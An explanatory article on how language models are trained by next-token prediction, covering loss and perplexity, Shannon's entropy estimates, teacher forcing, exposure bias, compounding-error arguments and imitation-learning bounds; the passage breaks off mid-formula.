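# Next-token training of language models and its limits: teacher forcing, exposure bias and what pretraining loss measures

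## How next-token training works

A language model is a program that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each thing that could come next. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini start by fitting such a program to an enormous body of mostly human-written text, with the single objective of giving high probability to whatever actually came next. To generate text, a computer picks a continuation according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the lengthened text. The model therefore has to continue its own output in use, although it learned by continuing text that other people wrote. Researchers have argued since at least 2015 about whether this difference does any harm. They also disagree about how much one can infer about a model's abilities from its loss, the single number used as its training score.

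### Tokens and the chain rule

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Before training, developers choose a tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens from a fixed list. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports that OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, has 100,278 distinct tokens, and that tokens average 4.79 characters each in a large collection of web pages. For each prediction, the model outputs 100,278 probabilities, one for each token, which add up to 1.

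Predicting one token at a time sounds like a modest thing to do with a document, but it loses nothing. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole sequence of tokens equals a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The chain rule writes the probability of the sentence "I took a long walk" as the probability of "I" at the start, times the probability of "took" after "I", times the probability of "a" after "I took", and so on to the end. The tokens before a given token are its prefix. The chain rule is an identity and assumes nothing about language, so a model with exactly right next-token probabilities would also have exactly right probabilities for whole books. Text drawn from it token by token would have the same statistics as real text, but no actual model has exactly right probabilities.

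### How one pass trains every position

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer holds a list of numbers for each position in the text and revises those lists layer by layer, largely through attention. For each position, attention computes a score against every other position, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function (which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials), and takes a weighted average of what the other positions hold.

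Left like that, training would be pointless. The position that has to predict "long" could simply copy "long" from one place to its right. The causal mask, a rule that lets each position use only itself and earlier positions, closes this loophole. Before the softmax, the program adds 0 to the score of every permitted pair of positions and minus infinity to every forbidden pair. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, forbidden positions get no weight at all. For four tokens, the size of the example in *Introduction to Transformers* (2023), the added numbers are

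$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&-\infty&-\infty&-\infty\\0&0&-\infty&-\infty\\0&0&0&-\infty\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

with a row for each position doing the looking and a column for each position it might look at. The first position sees only itself and the fourth sees everything up to and including itself. Each position then predicts the token one place to its right.

The model predicts each token using only the tokens before it, so a single pass over a text can produce predictions at every position in parallel. On "I took a long walk", the model predicts "took" from "I", "a" from "I took", "long" from "I took a" and "walk" from "I took a long". OLMo 2 1B trained on stretches of 4,096 tokens, so each pass over a stretch produced about that many graded predictions. The recurrent networks that transformers displaced could not do this, because they read a text one step at a time and each step depended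 on the internal state from the previous one. According to Vaswani and colleagues, the number of sequential operations grows with the length of the text for a recurrent layer but stays constant for an attention layer.

The parallel pass works only if all the inputs are available before it starts. Human text meets this condition, but the model's own text doesn't, because the model can't generate its fifth token until it has finished the fourth. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) draws the same contrast between training, when the program has every token of the output from the outset, and prediction, when it has only the tokens generated so far. Training on the model's own text would bring back the one-at-a-time loop. It would also make predictions hard to grade, since nobody knows the right next token after a prefix that no human wrote. Human text already exists and supplies the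 next token for each prefix, so the true prefix is the natural input.

### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

The grade for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average of these grades is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Training consists of adjusting the model's parameters, over and over, in whatever direction lowers this number. Suppose that a model reads "I took" and then meets the rest of the sentence:

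| Prefix | True next token | Probability the model gave it | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| I took | a | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| I took a | long | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| I took a long | walk | 0.8 | 0.223 |

The mean loss is 0.768 nats, where a nat is the unit that comes from using natural logarithms (one bit is 0.693 nats). Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss, here 2.15, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity is another name for the mean loss.

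The loss is zero if the model gave the true token a probability of 1, 4.6 nats if it gave it 0.01, and infinite if it gave it 0. The loss on any single prediction depends only on the true token's probability. In the example, the model gave "long" a probability of 0.25, and the loss is the same whether the other 0.75 went to sensible words such as "short" and "walk" or to gibberish.

Perplexity per token depends on the tokenizer. The three probabilities above multiply to 0.1. Suppose a second model gives the same phrase the same total probability, but its tokenizer splits "walk" into two pieces. Averaging over four tokens instead of three lowers the mean loss to 0.576 nats and the perplexity to 1.78, even though the prediction is no better. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes avoids this problem, because the tokenizer doesn't change that number. A byte is the unit in which computers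 store text, and plain English uses one per character. The phrase " a long walk", including spaces, takes 12 bytes, and a probability of 0.1 corresponds to a loss of 3.32 bits, so both models score 0.277 bits per byte.

Bits per byte does not make scores fully comparable, because they also depend on the data set and the training regimen. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), objecting to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki had proposed perplexity as a common measure for AI companies.

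### Shannon's guessing game and the entropy floor

The idea of measuring a text by how well someone can predict it goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he had a person guess an unfamiliar passage one symbol at a time, each symbol being one of 26 letters or a space. After a wrong guess, the person was told the right symbol and moved on to the next. The person guessed 89 of 129 symbols correctly. Most of the misses fell at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in the most ways. In a second version, the person kept guessing at each symbol until they got it right. Of 102 symbols, 79 took one guess, 8 took two, and 8 took more than five.

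Shannon noticed that the record of guesses contains the same information as the passage. An exact twin of the guesser could rebuild the text from the record. Where the record has a 1, the twin's first guess is right, and where it has a 5, the fifth is. Since most of the counts are 1, the record is much easier to compress than the original text. In this sense, prediction and compression are the same skill. A good coding scheme can store a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so "walk" at 0.8 takes about a third of a bit. A model's total loss on a text, measured in bits, is therefore roughly the size of the compressed file.

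From the guess counts Shannon estimated the entropy of English, which is the average uncertainty about the next letter that remains for the best possible predictor. If $q_i$ is the share of letters that took exactly $i$ guesses, the entropy lies between two bounds:

$$\sum_i i\,(q_i-q_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; H \;\le\; -\sum_i q_i\log_2 q_i$$

The upper bound is the entropy of the guess counts, with each count treated separately, and it holds for any guesser. Shannon proved the lower bound only for an ideal guesser, and used rough calculations to argue that it also holds for a human. The upper bound was 4.03 bits per letter when the guesser knew no preceding letters. With 100 letters known, the lower bound was 0.6 bits per letter and the upper bound was 1.3.

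Those figures rest on little data. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, object that Shannon used a single subject, and they reran the experiment on a much larger scale with paid online workers. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) lists estimates from other methods: 1.25 to 1.35 bits per character from an experiment in which people gambled on the next letter, 1.46 from data compression and 1.77 from string matching.

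Scheibner and colleagues write that performance at Shannon's guessing game is essentially the training objective of language models. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) disagrees, because Shannon's guesser only ranks the candidates, whereas a language model has to estimate their probabilities. That is correct about the procedure, and it explains why Shannon obtained a pair of bounds instead of a single number. But the objection is weaker than it sounds, because people who bet on the next letter reveal something like probabilities. A language model outputs its probabilities, so one can calculate its loss on each actual token directly.

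What carries over from Shannon is the notion of a floor. Write $p$ for the true distribution of next tokens and $q$ for the model's. The expected loss then splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[-\log q]=H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first term is the entropy of the text itself. The second, the KL divergence, is the extra loss from predicting with $q$ when $p$ is true. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ and $p$ are equal. Better training can reduce only the second term. A reported loss combines the two terms without showing how large each is. The 0.768 in the example might be nearly all entropy, because people vary in what they took, or it might be mostly KL divergence, because $q$ differs from $p$.

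The minimum possible loss on ordinary text is unknown. OpenAI's post says that a loss of zero is not expected and that the inherent entropy of the company's evaluation data is unknown. Scheibner and colleagues tried to find the minimum by giving four models longer and longer prefixes. With 100 characters of context, the loss per character on web text was within Shannon's bounds. It kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, the longest context they could measure, with no sign of levelling off, although the loss on poetry did seem to level off. A model's loss is only an upper bound on the entropy, so these results cannot establish the minimum. They do show that text far back in a document still helps to predict the next character, and that Shannon's 100 letters of context were too few to determine the entropy. The results are even compatible with an old conjecture that the entropy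 per character approaches zero as the context grows, although the decline is much slower than short passages would suggest.

### Teacher forcing and free-running generation

Training on the true prefix, known as teacher forcing, is older than the transformer. The name comes from Williams and Zipser (1989), *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*. In a recurrent network, the outputs at one step can influence the next, and early in training those outputs are mostly wrong. *Dynamic Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pearlmutter, 1990) describes how the trainer overwrites the output units with the desired values while the network runs, forcing them into the correct state. The program measures the error just before overwriting, because overwriting removes it. Williams and Zipser reported a radical reduction in training time. Pearlmutter adds that networks with more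 hidden units had run into difficulties, citing an earlier report (Pearlmutter, 1988).

The same survey describes a special case that is much like a modern language model. In a "Jordan net", the only loop runs from the network's outputs back to its inputs. Teacher forcing removes that loop, so each time step becomes a separate, ordinary training problem. A transformer that generates text also has only one loop, through the tokens it emits. Replacing those tokens with the true ones removes the loop, which is why the positions can be trained in parallel. For language models, then, teacher forcing means training each prediction on the true prefix from the data and never on the model's own output. Shannon's human guesser worked under the same conditions, since he always gave the guesser the right letter before the next guess, so the guesser never had to continue from a mistake.

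In free-running generation, the program samples a token from the model's probabilities (or takes the most likely one), adds it to the prefix and repeats, without being given the correct token at any step. After "I took a", for example, the model might give "walk" a probability of 0.6, "long" 0.25 and, because it is imperfect, "took" 0.01.

In the training text, the next token is "long". The program records a loss of 1.386 nats, adjusts the parameters to make "long" slightly more likely, and scores the next prediction on the prefix "I took a long". The model gave "walk" a higher probability, but this doesn't change the text it receives as input.

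During generation, the program draws "walk" six times in ten, and the model must continue from "I took a walk". This differs from the original sentence but is harmless, because the phrase is common in human writing. About once in a hundred draws, the program picks "took", which makes the prefix "I took a took". Hardly anything in the training data begins that way, so training has given the model little direct evidence of how to continue. The model may recover, or its later predictions may be worse than before. If each odd token makes further odd tokens more likely, the overall error grows with the length of the text, which is called compounding error.

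Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), who also wrote the sentence about the long walk, named this problem exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They studied recurrent networks for summarizing, translating and captioning, with vocabularies of around 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words. They call generation "very brittle" because the model is trained only on words from the data, never on its own predictions, so errors "quickly accumulate". *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) defines the term in much the same way. It adds that the problem comes from how the model is trained, not from the model's form, so training the same model differently might remove it.

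Both works apply the name to the mismatch between training and use, but it is more useful to keep it for any harm the mismatch causes. Nobody disputes the mismatch, which follows from the training procedure. Whether it does noticeable damage is an empirical question. It could well have done so in the recurrent networks of 2015 but not in much better predictors, whose own text is closer to the human text they trained on. Longer outputs make damage more likely, since an error can affect more of the text that follows it.

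### Pretraining and post-training

All of this describes pretraining, which produces a base model. The assistants and agents that people use have also gone through post-training, which often includes teacher forcing on example conversations instead of web pages. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that score well more probable. This is on-policy training, meaning that the model trains on sequences it generated itself. After a lot of it, the model's own output is no longer unlike the text it was trained on, so arguments about exposure bias apply most cleanly to base models. OpenAI's Pachocki describes pretraining as the stage that creates a model's capabilities and the later techniques as ways to elicit them, though he grants that progress in algorithms can blur the line between the phases.

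Ranzato and colleagues also criticized next-word training because the loss is computed one word at a time, whereas people judge a translation or summary as a whole. They did so with scores that measure its overlap with a human version. Both of their criticisms were prompted by recurrent networks but are still raised today, and they leave two questions about current language models. Does the gap between training on human text and generating from the model's own text matter? And what can we conclude from a low loss about what a model can do or how it will behave?

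## Theory: what a low loss guarantees about generated text

Teacher forcing uses only human prefixes, but a few lines of algebra show that a low loss still guarantees something about text that the model writes by itself. The guarantee gets weaker as the text gets longer.

### From single tokens to whole texts

Let $p(x)$ be the true probability of a whole text $x$ of $T$ tokens, and $q(x)$ the probability the model gives it. The KL divergence between these two distributions is the average, over real texts, of $\log p(x)/q(x)$. By the chain rule both probabilities are products of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum:

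$$\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{q(x_t\mid x_{<t})}$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the prefix before token $t$. Now average each term over real texts in two stages, first over the tokens that might follow a given prefix and then over the prefixes. The first average is the KL divergence between the true and the modelled next-token probabilities after that prefix. Hence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim p}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

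The left-hand side compares whole texts, and the right-hand side is the total excess loss under teacher forcing, meaning the loss above the entropy floor, summed over the text. The true prefixes used in teacher forcing make parallel training convenient, and they are also the prefixes over which the whole-text divergence is averaged. In statistical terms, minimizing the next-token loss is maximum likelihood estimation for entire sequences, as Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) state in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*.

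If the total is zero, every term is zero, and the model's probabilities are right after every prefix that people write. The model might assign absurd probabilities to the words that follow "I took a took", but it would never produce that prefix. A model that fits perfectly therefore has no exposure bias. The remaining question is how much harm a small misfit can do.

### How quickly the guarantee weakens

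Pinsker's inequality turns a KL divergence into a statement about probabilities. It concerns the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The event could be "the text contains a false statement" or anything else that one can check on a finished text. If the excess loss is $\varepsilon$ nats per token, then

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}=\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\varepsilon T}$$

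| Excess loss per token (nats) | Limit at 100 tokens | Limit at 1,000 tokens | Length at which the limit reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 20,000 tokens |
| 0.001 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 2,000 tokens |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | none | 200 tokens |

Total-variation distance never exceeds 1, so an upper limit of 1 gives no information. Rohatgi and colleagues note that under any rule that scores finished texts from 0 to 1, the model's average score falls below the human average by at most this distance, and that under some rule the gap equals the distance. Suppose that 90% of human answers to a question are correct. If the model's excess loss is 0.001 nats per token, at least 68% of its 100-token answers must be correct, but the guarantee drops to 19% for 1,000-token answers.

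The excess loss $\varepsilon$ of a real model is unknown because the entropy of human text is unknown, but comparing two models gives a lower bound for the worse one. If a newer model's loss on the same text is lower by 0.05 nats per token, the older model's $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.05, and Pinsker's inequality guarantees nothing about that model's output beyond 40 tokens.

Real models may do far better than the inequality requires, but a simple case comes close to its limit. Suppose a model's probabilities are perfect except that, at every step, it gives a total probability of $\lambda$ to tokens that no human would write there. Every legitimate token then gets $1-\lambda$ times its proper probability. The excess loss is $-\log(1-\lambda)$, which is nearly $\lambda$, and the share of texts with no such token is $(1-\lambda)^T$. With an excess loss of 0.001 nats, 37% of 1,000-token texts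 contain none. The total-variation distance is 0.63, close to Pinsker's upper bound of 0.71, so the loss alone cannot give a much stronger guarantee.

The leaky model also shows how the loss can miss exposure bias. No human text contains the stray tokens, so the model's behaviour after one of them has no effect on the loss. One leaky model might continue normally after each stray token, so that about one token in a thousand is odd. Another might produce gibberish from the first stray token to the end, which would make about 37% of the tokens in a 1,000-token text gibberish on average. The two models have the same loss on human text and the same total-variation distance from it, so only tests on text they generate can tell them apart.

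A large total-variation distance can also be harmless. In the LessWrong discussion *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, one commenter objects to inferring that text is incoherent or false because it is unlike the training data. For almost any two distributions that differ, the ratio between the probabilities they give to a text tends to become very large or very small as the text gets longer. For example, if one of two careful essayists prefers "whilst" and the other prefers "while", a reader can tell who wrote a long enough essay. The total-variation distance between them therefore approaches 1 as the essays get longer, even though neither writes worse than the other.

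### LeCun's argument that errors compound

The best-known case against generating text token by token uses the same formula as the leaky model. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and at the time also at Meta, put it on a slide in a Harvard lecture. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, supposes that every token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

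$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

For $e=0.01$, the chance of success is 0.37 at 100 tokens and 0.00004 at 1,000. Halving the error rate only doubles the length a model can reach with the same chance of success. LeCun concluded that such models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The formula follows from its assumptions, which are that errors are independent, equally likely at every token and impossible to undo. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and says the dispute is over those assumptions. The formula doesn't depend on teacher forcing, or even on language models. It would apply equally to a person who writes a proof and may never correct a line.

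LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, which is discussed in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). The argument doesn't need independence within a single answer. If $e_t$ is the chance of an error at token $t$ given no earlier errors, the chain rule gives the probability of an error-free answer as $\prod_t(1-e_t)$, whether or not errors are independent. Independence matters a great deal across answers, because errors cluster in hard questions. Suppose the error risk per token is zero for half of all questions and 0.02 for the other half. The average risk is still 0.01, but 57% of 100-token answers are correct, compared with 37% if every question had the average risk. At 1,000 tokens, half are correct instead of almost none.

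A model's risk of error is probably spread across tokens as unevenly as the misses of Shannon's guesser were. This unevenness doesn't make an answer more likely to be right if the average risk per token stays the same. A 100-token answer with 10 hard tokens, each with a 0.1 risk of error, and 90 safe ones is right with probability 0.35, slightly less than the 0.37 it would have if every token had a risk of 0.01. Unevenness helps when longer answers don't contain proportionally more hard tokens. If a 1,000-token answer has 20 hard tokens instead of 100, its chance of being right is 0.12 instead of 0.00003. The exponent should therefore be the number of hard tokens, which the length of the answer measures poorly.

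The argument depends mostly on the assumption that errors are permanent. LeCun's slide showed the correct answers as a small tree inside the tree of all possible token sequences. Leaving the small tree is final by definition, so $e$ covers only tokens after which no continuation could make the answer correct. An arithmetic slip doesn't count if the model can still write "that is wrong, the sum is 12". Measuring $e$ by counting ordinary slips and then putting it into the formula confuses two meanings of "error".

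Ordinary slips call for a formula with a second parameter. Let $r$ be the chance, at each token, that a model which has gone wrong gets back on track. The probability of being on track after $n$ tokens is then

$$\frac{r}{e+r}+\frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n$$

With $r=0$ this is LeCun's formula. With $e=0.01$ and $r=0.1$ it levels off at 0.91 and stays there at any length. Fridman raised the same possibility in the interview, asking whether training might pull a model back toward the truth. Miranda proposes testing which kind of formula fits the results of systems in which a verifier, a program that checks the output, guides the model. LeCun's version should fit best where the format doesn't allow corrections, such as a bare string of digits or a sequence of chess moves.

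### Lessons from imitation learning

Roboticists encountered the problem before language modellers did. In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings, such as recordings of someone driving. Language modelling fits this description if the prefix is the situation, the next token is the action, and the experts are the people who wrote the training text. Training only on situations the expert reached is called behaviour cloning, and teacher forcing is an example of it.

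Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the damage can grow with the square of the horizon, which is the number of steps $T$. Write $e$ for the learner's chance of a mistake per step, now measured in the expert's situations. At each step there is at most a chance $e$ of a first mistake, and a first mistake can ruin all the remaining steps. The expected number of ruined steps is therefore at most

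$$e\,\big(T+(T-1)+\dots+1\big)\approx \tfrac12\,e\,T^2$$

The published bound is $T^2e$, and the square cannot be removed in general. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) from sequence prediction, where the expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac T2-\frac{1-(1-2e)^{T+1}}{4e}+\frac12$$

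This happens in a sequence that uses only two symbols if each slip reverses all later outputs until another slip reverses them back. With $e=0.01$ and $T=100$, the model outputs one wrong symbol on average when it is always given the correct previous symbol, and about 29 when it is given its own previous output.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). It first trains a learner on recordings of the expert. Then the learner takes control, and the expert labels every situation it gets into with the action the expert would have taken. The learner trains again on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. A learner that drifts toward the edge of the road gets examples of how to steer back, which are missing from the recordings of an expert who never drifts.

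DAgger guarantees an extra cost of at most about $uTe$, which is linear in the horizon $T$. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. It is small on a wide road but can be as large as $T$ on a cliff edge, which makes the bound quadratic again. The error rate $e$ is also now measured on the situations that the learners reached during training. These may be harder to learn than the expert's, so the linear bound is not necessarily the smaller one.

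Applying DAgger literally to text would require people to supply the right next token after prefixes the model wrote, and to keep doing so as the model changed. Researchers have tried less demanding ways of training on a model's own output, with various aims and methods. But there is also reason to think the quadratic bound makes plain teacher forcing look worse than it is.

That bound starts from a count of mistakes. Language models minimize the logarithmic loss instead, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this changes the answer. Suppose that the learner picks the best fit to $n$ recordings from a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, and that the expert's own policy is in the set. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's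 by at most

$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward that a run can earn. The horizon does not appear. The proof uses the fact that the logarithmic loss fits the distribution of whole runs, as in the identity for texts above. It then looks at the probability that learner and expert disagree anywhere during a run. This probability is the same whichever of them is in control, because they pass through identical situations until their first disagreement. An error measured on the expert's runs therefore carries over to the learner's runs without growing.

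This is consistent with Pinsker's inequality, even though that bound grows with length. The table above held the excess loss per token constant as the texts got longer. Under Foster and colleagues' assumptions, longer recordings also contain more tokens to learn from, and the misfit over a whole run depends on the number of recordings. The excess per token therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/T$, which cancels the growth.

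The result requires that the candidates include the expert's policy and that the same parameters serve every step, as they do in a transformer. Otherwise the number of candidates grows with the horizon, and the bound depends on $T$ again. The total reward must also stay bounded, as when a judge gives one mark to a finished essay. If each step can earn a point, $R$ equals $T$ and the shortfall grows linearly with $T$. Human writers do not always continue a prefix in the same way, and for such random experts the shortfall shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. With a single bounded mark, the bound still does not depend on the horizon, but with points at every step, some tasks need a number of recordings proportional to $T^2$ under any algorithm, even one that can question the expert.

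Foster and colleagues tested the theory on learners with the same network design as their experts, so a perfect copy was possible, which is not guaranteed for a real language model. In a simulated walking task and in the Atari game Beamrider, longer runs did not noticeably widen the gap between learner and expert. The gap did widen with length in a small language task, where a transformer had to close a series of open brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert network, which, judging by the size of its weights, was more complex for longer bracket strings and so harder to copy.

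### When no setting of the parameters is right

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the true distribution. This seems hard to avoid when a network of limited size has to fit all the text on the internet. The identity for whole texts still holds, and the loss still measures the right divergence, but the model with the lowest divergence may no longer be the one that writes the best text.

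An invented example shows how. A developer has to choose between two models, and 1% of human texts are in a rare dialect.

- Model A is perfect on ordinary text and hopeless on the dialect, where it loses an extra 3 nats per token. Its average excess loss is 0.03 nats.
- Model B handles both kinds of text but leaks a probability of 0.02 at every token. Its excess loss is 0.0202 nats.

B has the lower loss, even though 99% of A's texts are faultless at any length and only 13% of B's are free of stray tokens after 100 tokens. Logarithmic loss severely penalizes a model for giving low probability to something that happens, even rarely. This penalty accumulates over every token of the rare text and can outweigh the penalty for a small flaw in all the other texts.

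Rohatgi and colleagues prove a general version. They measure error with the squared Hellinger distance, which is related to total variation, and compare the trained model with the best available candidate. In some cases, the best candidate's error stays fixed while the error of the model that training selects grows in proportion to $T$ until it reaches its maximum. They also prove that the error grows no faster than this, up to a constant factor, if no candidate gives any token a probability vastly smaller than its true probability.

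With enough data, a statistical method called the ρ-estimator would make a better choice. It compares candidates by the probabilities they give to whole texts and limits the influence of each text, so a few dialect documents could not rule out model A. Its error stays within a constant factor of the best available at any text length. However, it requires comparing every candidate with its strongest rival, which is impractical for a large network. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no method that adds up separate losses for each token can avoid a factor proportional to $T$ in the worst case. For one simple family of models, a standard assumption from cryptography implies that no efficient algorithm does much better. With only two possible tokens, learning the text in blocks of $K$ tokens reduces the factor to $T/K$, but the computation required grows steeply with $K$.

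These theorems show that the training objective can cause errors to compound, but they are weak grounds for predicting compounding in any actual model. The worst case for token-by-token losses uses separate parameters for each position and a best available error of $2^{-T}$, which is so small at 100 tokens that even a hundredfold increase would be undetectable. Real models have the opposite problem, a best available error that is too large. If a trained judge can nearly always tell a long document by the best available model from a human one, that error is already near its maximum, and multiplying it by $T$ gives no information. Rohatgi and colleagues themselves doubt that their notion of misspecification is meaningful for pretraining.

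### Entropy drift

One sign of compounding is measurable without any judgement of quality. If a model's probabilities were right, it would be exactly as uncertain about the next word in its own text as its loss on human text implies. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, compared the two quantities in four models, expressing both as perplexities:

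| Model | Training text | Perplexity on human text | Perplexity on its own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM (recurrent) | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| CNN-LSTM (recurrent) | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 (transformer) | WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 |

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was about as uncertain as a choice among 24 equally likely words when predicting human text, and among 61 when continuing its own. In its own text, the uncertainty started near the level expected from the loss and rose as the text got longer. The rise matters more than the gap itself, because a model that merely spread its probabilities too widely could show a constant gap from the first word. Braverman and colleagues also used Pinsker's inequality to derive a worst-case bound on the gap. The bound grows with the square root of the text's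 length, so a low loss alone does not rule out this kind of drift.

The drift persists in larger models. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested 19 base models with up to 72 billion parameters by having them continue Wikipedia articles, stories and programs for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly with position, while their uncertainty on their own text rose. For articles and stories, the gap between the two scaled as model size to the power of about −0.05, so a model ten times larger had a gap only about 11% smaller. For code, the exponent was about −0.3, so the same increase in size halved the gap. Newer model families improved somewhat faster than older ones.

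Their explanation is a leaky model without recovery. Imagine that a model goes off the rails for good whenever it emits an item that it saw only once in training. Human text is full of rare items, and more data brings in new ones. If the $i$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance per step of emitting a one-off after training on $m$ items is proportional to

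$$m^{1/\alpha-1}$$

For the articles and stories, $\alpha$ was close to 1, which makes the exponent close to zero, so more data hardly helps. For code, $\alpha$ was 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33, near the measured value. Three data sets are weak evidence for a law, and the toy model assumes that a slip is permanent. The agreement makes it plausible that rare items cause the drift, but it doesn't show that real models fail to recover from them.

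Users seldom see the full drift because developers suppress it by excluding unlikely tokens or by lowering the temperature, which shifts probability toward the most likely tokens. Cao and colleagues found that lower temperatures and instruction tuning (post-training on example requests and answers) both reduced the uncertainty but raised the loss on human text. Both methods made the models steadier by removing some of the variety found in human writing.

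This trade-off is avoidable in principle. Braverman and colleagues showed that raising the probability of each whole text to a suitable power and then rescaling removes the mismatch without increasing the loss. Rescaling requires a sum over every possible text, so they also devised a shortcut that looks one word ahead and makes a word less likely if the model would be very uncertain after it. Cao and colleagues extended this lookahead to the whole remaining text. They proved that an algorithm can remove nearly all of the mismatch in a feasible number of steps without increasing the loss, if it can learn to predict how uncertain the model will be after each candidate token. They consider their version impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

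## Theory: what an average over tokens leaves out

The loss is an average over tokens, so each kind of token counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the data. If a share $f_k$ of all tokens is of kind $k$, and the model's mean loss on them is $L_k$, then

$$L=\sum_k f_k\,L_k$$

Suppose a model needs some skill to predict one token in 100,000, and its loss on those tokens falls from 5.0 nats to 0.1. The probability it gives to the right token rises from 0.7% to 90%, so it goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. The average loss over all tokens falls by only about 0.00005 nats. If commas make up 5% of tokens, lowering the loss on each comma by 0.001 nats reduces the average by the same amount.

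People do not use a model's skills in the proportions found in its training data. Someone whose questions all need the rare skill depends on it in every answer. A skill that contributes little to the average loss may still be common enough to learn, since a training set of a trillion tokens contains 10 million examples of it. But the average can't show whether the model has learned it, because a fall of 0.05 nats could include the gains from a thousand such skills or from none.

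### Confident mistakes with a low loss

Averaging can also hide a mistake inside a single text. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* for a task in which a model has to copy a string of bits. Their proof builds on an earlier theorem that, for most transformers in current use, changing a small enough share of the input, other than its last token, hardly changes the output probabilities.

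If a model confidently copies strings of zeros of any length, changing one bit of a long enough string to a 1 barely changes the model's probabilities, so it writes a 0 there too and gets the copy wrong. Even if it gave the 1 a probability of only 0.001, the mistake would add 6.9 nats to the total loss, or 0.007 nats to the mean over 1,000 bits. As the string gets longer, the mean loss can approach zero while the copy stays wrong. Veličković and colleagues saw this pattern in a small transformer trained on copying and in Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, though Gemma's results were noisier. The longer the string, the less likely either model was to copy a final 1, and the closer its loss came to the loss on a string of zeros.

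A copy with one wrong bit in 1,000 is nearly right, and its low loss reflects that. The low loss is misleading only when one wrong token can make the whole output useless, as in a password or a line of code. Veličković and colleagues cite Fang and colleagues (2025), who attribute this problem to averaging and propose measuring perplexity on a subset of the tokens.

Their other argument applies even to a single answer. Suppose that a model answers yes-or-no questions, always gives its preferred answer a probability of $1-\gamma$, and is right a share $a$ of the time. Its loss is

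$$L=-a\log(1-\gamma)-(1-a)\log\gamma$$

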